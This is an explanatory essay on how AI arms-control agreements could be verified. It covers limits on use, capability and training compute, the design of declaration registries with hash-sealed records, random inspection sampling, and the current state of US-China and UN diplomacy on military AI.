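# Registries and independent capability assessments for verifying AI arms-control agreements

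## What AI arms control could limit and what verification must show

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. Some agreements cap numbers. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Others ban a whole class of weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does, or govern conduct in war. No such treaty covers artificial intelligence (AI), although some experts and practitioners increasingly call for one between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American journal of defence and strategy. The journal itself is sceptical because AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, governments dislike disclosing what their systems can do, and nobody knows how large the military advantage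 will be.

Whether states could detect cheating depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A satellite photograph of a new building beside a large electrical substation is evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the building is a secret data centre, and the accused state will offer another explanation.

Most verification begins with a declaration, a state's formal statement of its assets and activities that the agreement covers. Inspectors check a declaration for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and for completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). A state that accurately describes three data centres and leaves out a fourth has made a correct but incomplete declaration. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can ask to visit a declared site but may have to search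 a whole country for an undeclared one, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that no such site exists.

Defection means breaking an agreement, secretly or openly, for advantage while others keep it. Open defection is obvious without verification, as when Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of voluntary European transparency measures. Verification is meant to detect secret defection, in which the honest parties keep observing a limit that their rival is breaking.

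### Three tools

A compliance registry is a record of the parties' commitments, their declarations and any findings on whether they complied. Some of it is public and some is restricted, because an enemy could use a full list of a state's computing sites to choose targets. The registry dates each declaration so that later discoveries can be compared with what the state claimed, but it cannot detect violations by itself. "Compliance registry" is not an established term in arms control, and no single published proposal appears to combine such a registry with the other two tools. Each tool has its own precedents, but nobody has tried using all three together.

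An independent capability assessment is a test of what an AI system can do, run by someone other than its developer or the state that owns it. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, software tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may have had poor tools or too little time. Governments have started to discuss methods. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected to exchange with China "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a much smaller step than letting each country's experts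 test the other's models.

Conditional technology cooperation is access to technology, chips or know-how that a state keeps only while it complies. It gives a government something to lose if inspectors catch it cheating. The United States already restricts China's purchases of high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Those licences follow American export policy, whereas a conditional scheme would tie them to findings about arms-control compliance. Such a scheme would give little leverage over a state that could make equivalent chips at home.

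### Five things an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit AI's use, deployment or capability, the computing used to train it, or the research behind it. The choice largely determines what verification can achieve, because an outsider with satellites, spies and some negotiated access can observe very different things in each case.

A limit on use forbids an act, such as attacking a power grid with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Outsiders can often see the effects of a breach, such as a grid failure or a missile launch, but seldom what caused them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A limit on use also gives no warning,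 because the evidence appears only when the limit is breached.

Deployment means putting a system into service. Limits on deployment have worked for missiles and bombers, which are bulky and easy for inspectors to count. An AI model is a file of numbers, and a ministry can copy it to a military server overnight without moving anything a satellite could photograph. From outside, a rival would see contracts, exercises and the vehicles or drones that contain an army's software. An inspector inside a command post could establish which model was running there on the day of the visit, but would learn little about which model ran there afterwards.

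Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It is closest to the danger that worries governments, but it has no outward sign until someone runs the model. An outsider therefore needs access to the model or to a test that both sides trust. With access, an outsider can measure capability, which they cannot hope to do for use or deployment, but the measurement does not show whether the tested model is the one the armed forces have.

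Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and large amounts of it require physical infrastructure that outsiders can detect. A leading AI chip of 2023 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The larger cluster would draw more than 100 megawatts, the demand of a small city. Outsiders can photograph the building, cooling plant and power lines, and can trace chip purchases. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, so a compute limit also needs checks at the chip and the data centre.

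Limits on research are the hardest of the five to verify. A ban might cover work on AI that designs weapons, or on AI that improves itself. Outsiders can watch publications and hiring, and they can notice when publication stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and correctly inferred a secret bomb programme, but such an inference would not convince an inspectorate. A small team with modest computers can do important work in AI, and much of that work looks the same whether its purpose is civilian or military.

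Of the five, use and capability matter most but offer an outsider the least advance evidence. Training compute offers the most, but it is only a stand-in for what governments fear. A sensible agreement would combine them, using compute to identify which models exist and tests to establish what those models can do.

### The hard case: a human in the decision

States could agree that humans must take part in major military decisions. This rule is popular and easy to state, but it is the kind of limit on AI use that is hardest to verify.

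*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A drone with a camera, an onboard computer, a radio and a warhead might have two modes. In one, it sends a picture to an operator, who approves the strike. In the other, the software strikes when the picture matches a stored profile. The drone's parts are the same in both modes, and the difference may be one setting. An inspector who takes the drone apart learns that it could attack without an operator, but not whether it does. Even an army that truly keeps the operator in place through years of peace could change the setting in the first hour of a war.

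Observing a weapon in combat gives only limited evidence of human control. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack. Intercepted radio traffic would show that a drone was in contact with someone, but the link might carry only video. Radio silence could mean that the drone was operating autonomously or that the enemy was jamming the link. A state might offer its own logs, with a time-stamped approval for each strike, but it could forge them, and genuine logs would expose its tactics to a rival.

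A rule that requires a human to take part in targeting decisions must also define what counts as taking part. An operator may pick the target, approve the machine's choice, watch with the power to stop it, or only switch the weapon on. In the last case, the operator may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations at three seconds each satisfies the wording of the rule. Verification cannot resolve this ambiguity, because inspectors with perfect information would still disagree about whether the rule had been broken.

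A rule requiring human control of weapons may hold without inspection where each side wants it anyway, as with nuclear launch. The United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither has shown a wish to hand that decision to software. The rule is less likely to hold without inspection on the battlefield, where the need for speed and the risk of jamming both favor weapons that act without human control. Liao says that China's armed forces have looked to AI in order to decide faster than an adversary. A narrower rule would help, for instance one that names the weapons it covers and requires a recorded approval for each strike, since inspectors could at least ask for the record.

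### Why a compute limit drifts

A limit on training compute avoids these questions about intention, but it measures an input rather than capability itself. As researchers find better algorithms and training data, developers need fewer operations to reach the same result, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable systems over time.

The arithmetic is simple. Let C₀ be the compute that some dangerous ability requires on the day the agreement takes effect, and let h be the time in which progress halves that requirement. After a time t the requirement is

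C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

If the computation needed for an ability starts at C₀ operations and halves every h years, developers can reach the ability without crossing a threshold of L operations after h × log₂(C₀/L) years. Suppose the ability needs 4 × 10^26 operations at the start, the threshold is 10^26, and the halving time is one year, a figure assumed only to simplify the arithmetic. The threshold then gives two years of protection. After four years, the ability needs 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold.

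Training compute also excludes much of what developers do after training a model. They can let the model reason for longer on each problem, connect it to software tools, or use its answers to train a smaller model. Each of these can add capability with comparatively little extra training.

Parties could lower the threshold on a schedule, but smaller training runs are harder to detect. With h at one year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 within three years. The 10,000 chips that needed about 290 days for the original run would need 36 for the smaller one, and 1,000 chips could do it in a year from one corner of an ordinary data centre. Newer chips would need even less room. Each cut also brings more harmless commercial runs under the rule. A compute limit therefore becomes either less closely tied to danger or harder to verify. It still has an advantage over a capability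 limit, because the evidence can appear before the model exists. Parties that adopt a compute limit should treat the number as provisional and use test results to decide when to revise it.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not yet agreed to anything this detailed. The United States and China held the first AI dialogue under their trade-consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on another exchange by November. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the American text has "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI".

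War on the Rocks does not count the dialogue or the channel as arms control because neither has a mechanism for verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and communicate more easily. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But a hotline carries only what a government chooses to send, so it would not reveal a violation that the government wanted to hide.

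Even the channel's basic terms were unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, described the September meeting as short of time. It listed questions for November: which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. If the governments adopted an answer to the last question, it would be a compliance term.

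Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding, and neither side has explained how it will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The rule is therefore publicly known only from Bessent's oral summary, and it would be hard to verify even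 if it were carefully written down.

Whether the exchange due by November took place remains unconfirmed. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business press, still listed the next dialogue for that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Expectations were modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

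States discuss autonomous weapons separately at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of governmental experts had submitted a report that set out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol based on those elements.

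The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. It gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to block one. Russia worked to obstruct stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, while more than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted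 a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations a month earlier. Any instrument the experts draft will face the problem of the drone with two modes, and the convention has no standing inspectorate to address it.

### An invented agreement between States A and B

A simple invented agreement shows what verification would have to establish if two governments went further. State A and State B are military rivals with advanced AI industries. They accept two rules. Under the declaration rule, each declares every training run above 10^26 operations, whether a ministry or a private company carries it out. Under the deployment limit, neither gives its armed forces a model that completes an agreed simulated network attack in more than 10% of attempts. Both numbers are illustrative. Nobody has derived them from an estimate of where danger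 begins, and real negotiators might choose quite different ones.

Under the agreement, either state may train models of any size if it declares them. A company in State A may own a model that succeeds in 40% of attempts, so long as the armed forces do not get it. State A could therefore be in full compliance while a single file transfer to its armed forces would put it in breach. Both states accept this weakness because neither would give up its civilian industry.

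To trust that State A is following the declaration rule, State B must know that each run on State A's list used the compute State A declared, and that no run above the threshold is missing. For the deployment limit, State B must know which models State A's armed forces hold, and that each stays at or below 10% even when capable testers try hard to make it succeed. It must also know that the tested model is the one in service, and that nobody has since improved it with new training or better tools.

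A state can break the capability limit with a model it never had to declare. Suppose State B trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, too few to require a declaration. If algorithms have improved enough, that model may still complete the simulated attack in more than 10% of attempts, and State B breaks the agreement as soon as its armed forces receive it. State A could check all of State B's declarations, find each one correct and the list complete, and still not know that the model exists.

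## How to design a public registry of commitments and declarations

A registry would not have revealed State B's undeclared model, because State B had no duty to register it. How far inspectors and rivals can rely on a registry for the runs it covers depends on how its rules are drafted, beginning with who has to register.

### Who registers and what triggers an entry

States A and B must declare their companies' runs as well as their own, so each government needs a domestic law requiring its companies to report their runs to it. Otherwise a ministry could omit a run it did not know about, and the other state could not tell whether the omission was deliberate. Each entry should name the company, but the state should sign it and take responsibility for it.

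*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a domestic system of this kind. Each national government would keep a central database of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Developers would register each model before deploying it publicly, confirm or correct the entry twice a year, and pay a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover if they failed to comply. Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that those models were registered, so an unregistered model would have few lawful customers. Registration would keep the government informed, but developers would not need a license to deploy a model.

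Public deployment is the wrong trigger for requiring a filing under an arms-control agreement, because a ministry that trains a model for its own use and never releases it would never have to file. Existing government registers have the same gap.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires two kinds of declaration. Developers of general-purpose models must notify the European Commission within two weeks once training compute passes 10^25 operations, or once they know that it will. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must enter them in an EU database. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.

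Since 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion with its internet regulator. Comparable generative AI services have had to be filed since 2023. The regulator publishes lists of the filings it has accepted. These rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that only the armed forces use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold as States A and B, 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but it does not create a register. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes full effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes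 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) report. Neither California nor New York can regulate the federal armed forces, so their laws would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained for itself.

For military AI, there are only voluntary declarations. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed one, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The United States and China opted out, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports. The declaration, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), asks states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails throughout a system's life and provide ways of reporting incidents. A state can do all of this without showing a rival anything. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial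 Intelligence*, argues for adapting Europe's existing exchanges of military information to AI, which would at least give rivals some information. However, Russia has withdrawn from those exchanges, which is a bad sign for this approach.

At a workshop in May 2024, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked diplomats to score ten possible measures from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact (Puscas, 2024, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). A registry of systems was not on the list. Joint declarations on risky uses, which could include promises to refrain from some of them, scored 3.2 for acceptability and 3.6 for impact. Voluntarily publishing lessons from testing scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety scored 2.8 for acceptability, and a UN expert group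 on confidence-building scored 2.5, the lowest score of all.

Puscas cautions that the scores reflect only the views of the states that took part. She suggests that some states may have worried about duplicating work, and that smaller delegations may have lacked the capacity for new processes. Still, these diplomats were more willing to make declarations than to create new bodies, though a compliance registry needs somebody to run it.

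States A and B need a trigger that comes before release. Each could open an entry thirty days before any run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, and complete the entry when the run ends. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the model and resume a month later under a new project name, so the count has to include all of the model's training. A run that unexpectedly exceeds the threshold should need an entry that day.

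None of this covers a smaller model that State B gives to its armed forces. To cover one, the parties would have to add a separate duty to register any model the armed forces adopt for network operations, whatever its training compute. Generals would dislike this much more than the declaration rule, because a rival could learn from the list which tools they rely on.

### What an entry contains and who may read it

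McKernon and colleagues would keep entries to a minimum, but each would still cover a lot: the developer, the model's size and general design, the compute used in training and afterwards, the amount and origin of the data, the hardware, the security measures, the results of the developer's own tests and the arrangements for monitoring the model after release. An arms-control registry could drop the origin of the data, but it would have to add the site of the training run and whether the armed forces hold the model. REAIM asks states to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, which suggests another useful field. A model that an army registered for planning supply convoys would then need a new entry before the army used it for network operations.

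Other agreements and laws offer several ways to keep some of this information from the public. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, which governs exports of conventional weapons, may share their annual reports with only the treaty's secretariat and the other members, so the Stimson Center (2025) could analyse only the public reports. Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention also decides whether outsiders may read its annual report, according to CBW Events (2025). The EU's database will have a closed section for police and border-control systems.

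A state that has to publish or withhold a whole report will often withhold it because of one sensitive line. Setting access separately for each field avoids this. The sample entry below is invented and uses three levels of access. Anyone can read the public fields. Only State B and a small joint secretariat, whose staff both governments appoint, can read the restricted ones. State A keeps the sealed files and deposits a code that can later show whether they have been changed.

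| Field | State A's entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and version | A-014, version 2 (version 1 remains on file) | Public |
| Rule | Declaration of training runs above 10^26 operations | Public |
| Signed by | Ministry of Industry | Public |
| Developer | Northgate Computing, a private company | Public |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 operations (version 1 planned 1.8 × 10^26) | Public |
| Held by the armed forces | No | Public |
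| Filing record | Version 1 on time, version 2 nine days late | Public |
| Dates of the run | 10 January to 3 July 2027 | Restricted |
| Site | Name and coordinates of one data centre | Restricted |
| Chips | 40,000, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second | Restricted |
| Developer's own test | 14% of attempts at the agreed network attack succeeded | Restricted |
| Training logs and model file | State A keeps the files; the registry shows their hash codes | Sealed |
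| Findings | Late filing; no other finding | Public |

State B can check whether the entry's figures are consistent with each other. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 40,000 chips perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 174 days, or about 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which matches the declared total. A mismatch would have given State B a precise question to ask. The match is weak evidence of honesty, since anyone inventing an entry would make sure its figures were consistent.

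The dates are restricted because anyone who knew both the compute and the length of the run could work out the size of the cluster. The test result is restricted because, at 14%, the model is over the limit for State A's armed forces, and publishing the figure would show criminal groups which model to steal.

### Sealing a record now and opening it later

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives a code of 256 bits. Anyone who has the file can compute the code quickly, but there is no known practical way to recover the file from the code or to make a different file that gives the same code. Changing a single comma changes the code completely. State A can therefore deposit the code today and keep the file private. If it hands over the file two years later, State B can compute the file's code and compare it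 with the deposited one. A match shows that State A has not altered the file since the deposit.

The seal is worthless if State B can guess the contents. Suppose State A seals only the name of a site, and State B knows of 5,000 data centres in the country. State B can hash all 5,000 names on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, State A joins a long random number r to the record m before hashing, and deposits

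c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. If r has 256 random bits, State B would have to try up to 2^256 values for every name on its list, which no computer could do. To open the seal, State A discloses both r and m.

A drone may have two modes, one under human control and one autonomous. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) call it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They propose using hashing to check afterwards whether a human ordered a particular attack. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots.

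In their scheme, the operator's console records what the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording. A hash of it is stored, with the time of the order to attack, in a device they call a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to examination. The console also sends the hash and time stamp to another glass box on the weapon, which logs the time of firing. The order must have come before the shot, and the presence of the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. Inspectors from a treaty body periodically collect the hashes. States would also have to register every remotely operated weapon with that body, so that inspectors know which boxes to read.

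The body's database would contain only codes and times, so an enemy who stole it would learn nothing about tactics. The codes don't need a random number because hours of video are impossible to guess, but a compute declaration would need one because its fields are short enough to guess.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) describes how the checks would run. The treaty body would ask for the original recording months after the attack, when it no longer mattered to the fighting, and would choose cases at random or where somebody had raised a doubt. Doubts might arise from reactions too quick for a human, or from a swarm that split into more groups than the army had operators to control. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. States could begin without a treaty if they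 trusted an intermediary to hold the codes. He says researchers still have to develop and test the scheme and systematically study how a state might cheat it.

The most obvious way to cheat is to seal a false record. A hash shows that nobody has changed a recording since it was deposited, but an officer could have pretended to operate a console for the camera while the software chose the targets. State A could likewise seal a false training log on the first day. It could not later change that log without detection, and over the following years State B could gather electricity figures, chip invoices and perhaps a defector's testimony, any of which might contradict it.

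The sealing rules must also prevent some simpler tricks. State A could deposit ten different logs and later open whichever suited it, so the registry should accept only one seal for each version of an entry. State A could also claim to have lost the random number, so the agreement should treat failure to open a seal by the deadline as a breach in itself. Some cryptographic proofs, unlike a plain hash, can establish a fact about a sealed file without opening it.

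Inspectors can also use the model file's hash to check quickly whether the model on a military server is the one that testers examined. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, because any later adjustment, however harmless, changes the hash.

### Keeping every version

An annual return would be too slow for AI. A large cluster can complete a declarable run in a month, so State A could train a model and hand it to its armed forces long before a yearly deadline. The sample entry is therefore based on an assumed rule that State A must report the end of a run within 21 days. The twice-yearly review that McKernon and colleagues propose would also be too slow on its own, but it could supplement these reports by catching out-of-date details.

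The registry must never overwrite earlier text when a commitment is updated. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes its safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reader who had only the new version could not tell that the pledge had ever existed.

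Anthropic was free to change a voluntary policy, and it did so openly. Between rival states, a similar edit could hide a retreat from a promise the other side had relied on. A registry should therefore show the old wording next to the new, with the date of the change, the official who made it and the reason given. Corrections alone should carry no penalty. State A's second version raised its declared compute by a third. If that correction had brought a penalty, the ministry would have had good reason to leave the old figure in place.

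Hashing can also protect the registry from its own staff. The code for each new entry covers the code before it, so that

h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ e(n) ),

where e(n) is the nth entry. If somebody alters entry 14, the codes of entry 14 and every later entry change. Both governments keep a copy of the latest code, and either can recompute the chain and see that the history no longer gives the same result. A clerk under pressure could still refuse to accept an entry, so each filing should produce a signed receipt.

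### Who records a finding

In most registers, nobody has the authority to judge the declarations. The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no international organisation to implement it. Its support unit collects members' declarations and gives administrative help. Members voted in 2022 to enlarge the unit from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation.

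States A and B could set up a joint commission, but with equal numbers on each side it would deadlock over any serious accusation. The registry should be able to record a deadlock. It could show State B's allegation, State A's reply and the commission's finding as separate dated fields, with the finding marked "not agreed" until the commission reached one. The secretariat could record plain facts on its own authority, such as a late filing or figures that are arithmetically inconsistent, so that the states would not have to negotiate over them.

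Outsiders can also make findings if the public fields contain enough information. The best evidence of this comes from companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated pictures. Apple joined in 2024. Nobody set up a system to monitor what the companies did next, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

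The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 judgements. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 items, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "empowering" a trust and safety team, which no rubric could define with certainty.

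The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored nothing there, and the best three scored two points out of three. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this average, but the company scores it reports work out to 8 points out of 48, which is 17%.)

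A company that scored zero in this study had published no adequate evidence, but it may still have protected its models. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing full details of security measures could help someone steal the models. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such products received the points automatically.

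The study therefore measured disclosure, which is all that the public part of a state registry can measure. Its drafting lessons apply well to state registries. A commitment should specify what evidence would show that it has been fulfilled, and an entry should distinguish "not applicable" from "done". Security measures belong in a restricted field that a rival's inspectors can read, to keep the details from thieves.

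### What happens when an entry is late or missing

Two long-running international systems of declarations show how states behave when nothing happens to those that stay silent.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms dates from 1991. By 31 May each year, governments report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons, and those able to also report small arms. The UN publishes the reports. Participation fell from 74 states in 2023 to 65 in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The most recent count, by the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat, is 72 reports for the 2025 round (which covers transfers made in 2024), or little more than a third of the UN's 193 members.

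Every such count is provisional because some reports arrive late. An earlier edition of the ATT Secretariat's figures showed 68 reports for the 2024 round, which covered transfers made in 2023, and the newest edition shows 76. If a registry displayed only the running total, readers couldn't tell which governments had met the deadline.

According to UNODA, the arms register covers an estimated 90% or so of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Every transfer involves two states, so if the buyer doesn't report a sale, the seller still may, and if both report, anyone can compare their figures. The published reports have given researchers and neighbouring states a usable picture of who is arming whom. But the register cannot make an importer buy less, and it reveals little about weapons that a country builds for its own forces. It has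 also caused disputes. China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s in protest at the United States listing arms sold to Taiwan.

No second government has a record of most training runs, just as none has a record of most weapons a state builds for itself. Chip exports are different because the selling country can also record them. A state's registry entry would be more credible if a country that sold it chips had registered the sale.

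Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are asked to submit a report by 15 April each year. The reports cover research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Seventeen states submitted one in 1987, and a record 113 did in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 reports had arrived for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record. About two in five of the 189 members still do not report.

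The returns have made it normal, even in tense regions, for governments to tell others where their high-security laboratories are and what their biological defence programmes do. Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia have each filed in at least three of the past five years. But Israel has not signed the convention, and Egypt and Syria have signed without ratifying it, so none of the three is required to report.

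The returns have been much less useful for judging compliance. The Soviet Union, for example, filed them while running a vast secret weapons programme. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a study based on 53 interviews, traces their limited value to low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and how few people analyse them. According to CBW Events (2025), governments discussing improvements in Geneva in August 2025 faced a dilemma. Fuller forms would give other states more information, but they would take more work to complete, so fewer states would return them. Some delegations preferred to develop verification measures instead.

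With only two parties, States A and B would notice a missing return at once. But an empty month in State B's record could mean that it trained nothing, that a clerk forgot to file, or that it is hiding a training run. The arms register addresses this with nil reports, in which a government states that it has nothing to declare. In its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), UNODA again asks for nil reports and also accepts "rolling" ones, which remain valid for more than one year.

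States A and B should require a new nil report every quarter, not a rolling one, because the point is to make an official sign again each time. The secretariat would mark an overdue report as late in the public record the next morning, without waiting for a meeting. After thirty days, the other state could demand a written explanation, and that demand would also be public.

A nil report makes it harder for State B to blame an oversight if a hidden run is discovered, because State B and a named official will both have signed a false statement. The official may have preferred not to sign it. The report does not make the run easier to detect, so it gives State B a reason to hesitate only if State B thinks the run might be found.

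## How to find what a state did not declare

Inspectors can check whether State B's declaration is correct by sampling items from its list, and they can calculate in advance their chance of catching a false entry. To check whether the declaration is complete, they have to search for things that are on no list, and any estimate of their chance of finding them is mostly guesswork.

### Sampling what is on the list

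Suppose State B declares a data centre with 1,000 server racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and has secretly altered 50 of them by fitting faster chips than it declared. Inspectors don't need to open every rack. If they choose at random, each choice has a 95% chance of missing the altered ones, so the chance that n choices find at least one is about

P = 1 − 0.95^n.

With 59 racks, P is about 95%, or slightly higher because inspectors would not open the same rack twice. The size of the site hardly matters. The same 59 checks would be enough at a site with 10,000 racks if State B had altered 500 of them.

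Smaller violations are much harder to detect. If State B altered only five of the 1,000 racks, inspectors who opened 59 would find an altered one about 26% of the time, and they would have to open about 450 to raise that chance to 95%. Negotiators therefore have to decide on the smallest violation worth catching before they can set the number of racks to open. The calculation assumes that the host learns which racks were chosen too late to swap anything, and that inspectors recognise every altered rack they open. If they recognise only half, the original 95% falls to about 78%.

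Now suppose that all 1,000 racks are as declared, but State B has another 1,000 undeclared racks in a converted warehouse 200 kilometres away. The inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so they cannot pick a rack in the warehouse, even if they open every rack on the list.

Only a search could find the warehouse, and a failed search is hard to interpret. Say State A starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and its search would find an existing site half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls to

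(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the search would find a hidden site only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to about 18%, and State A has learned almost nothing. But State A doesn't know how good its search is. The best guide is past cases in which governments hid weapons programmes from inspectors.

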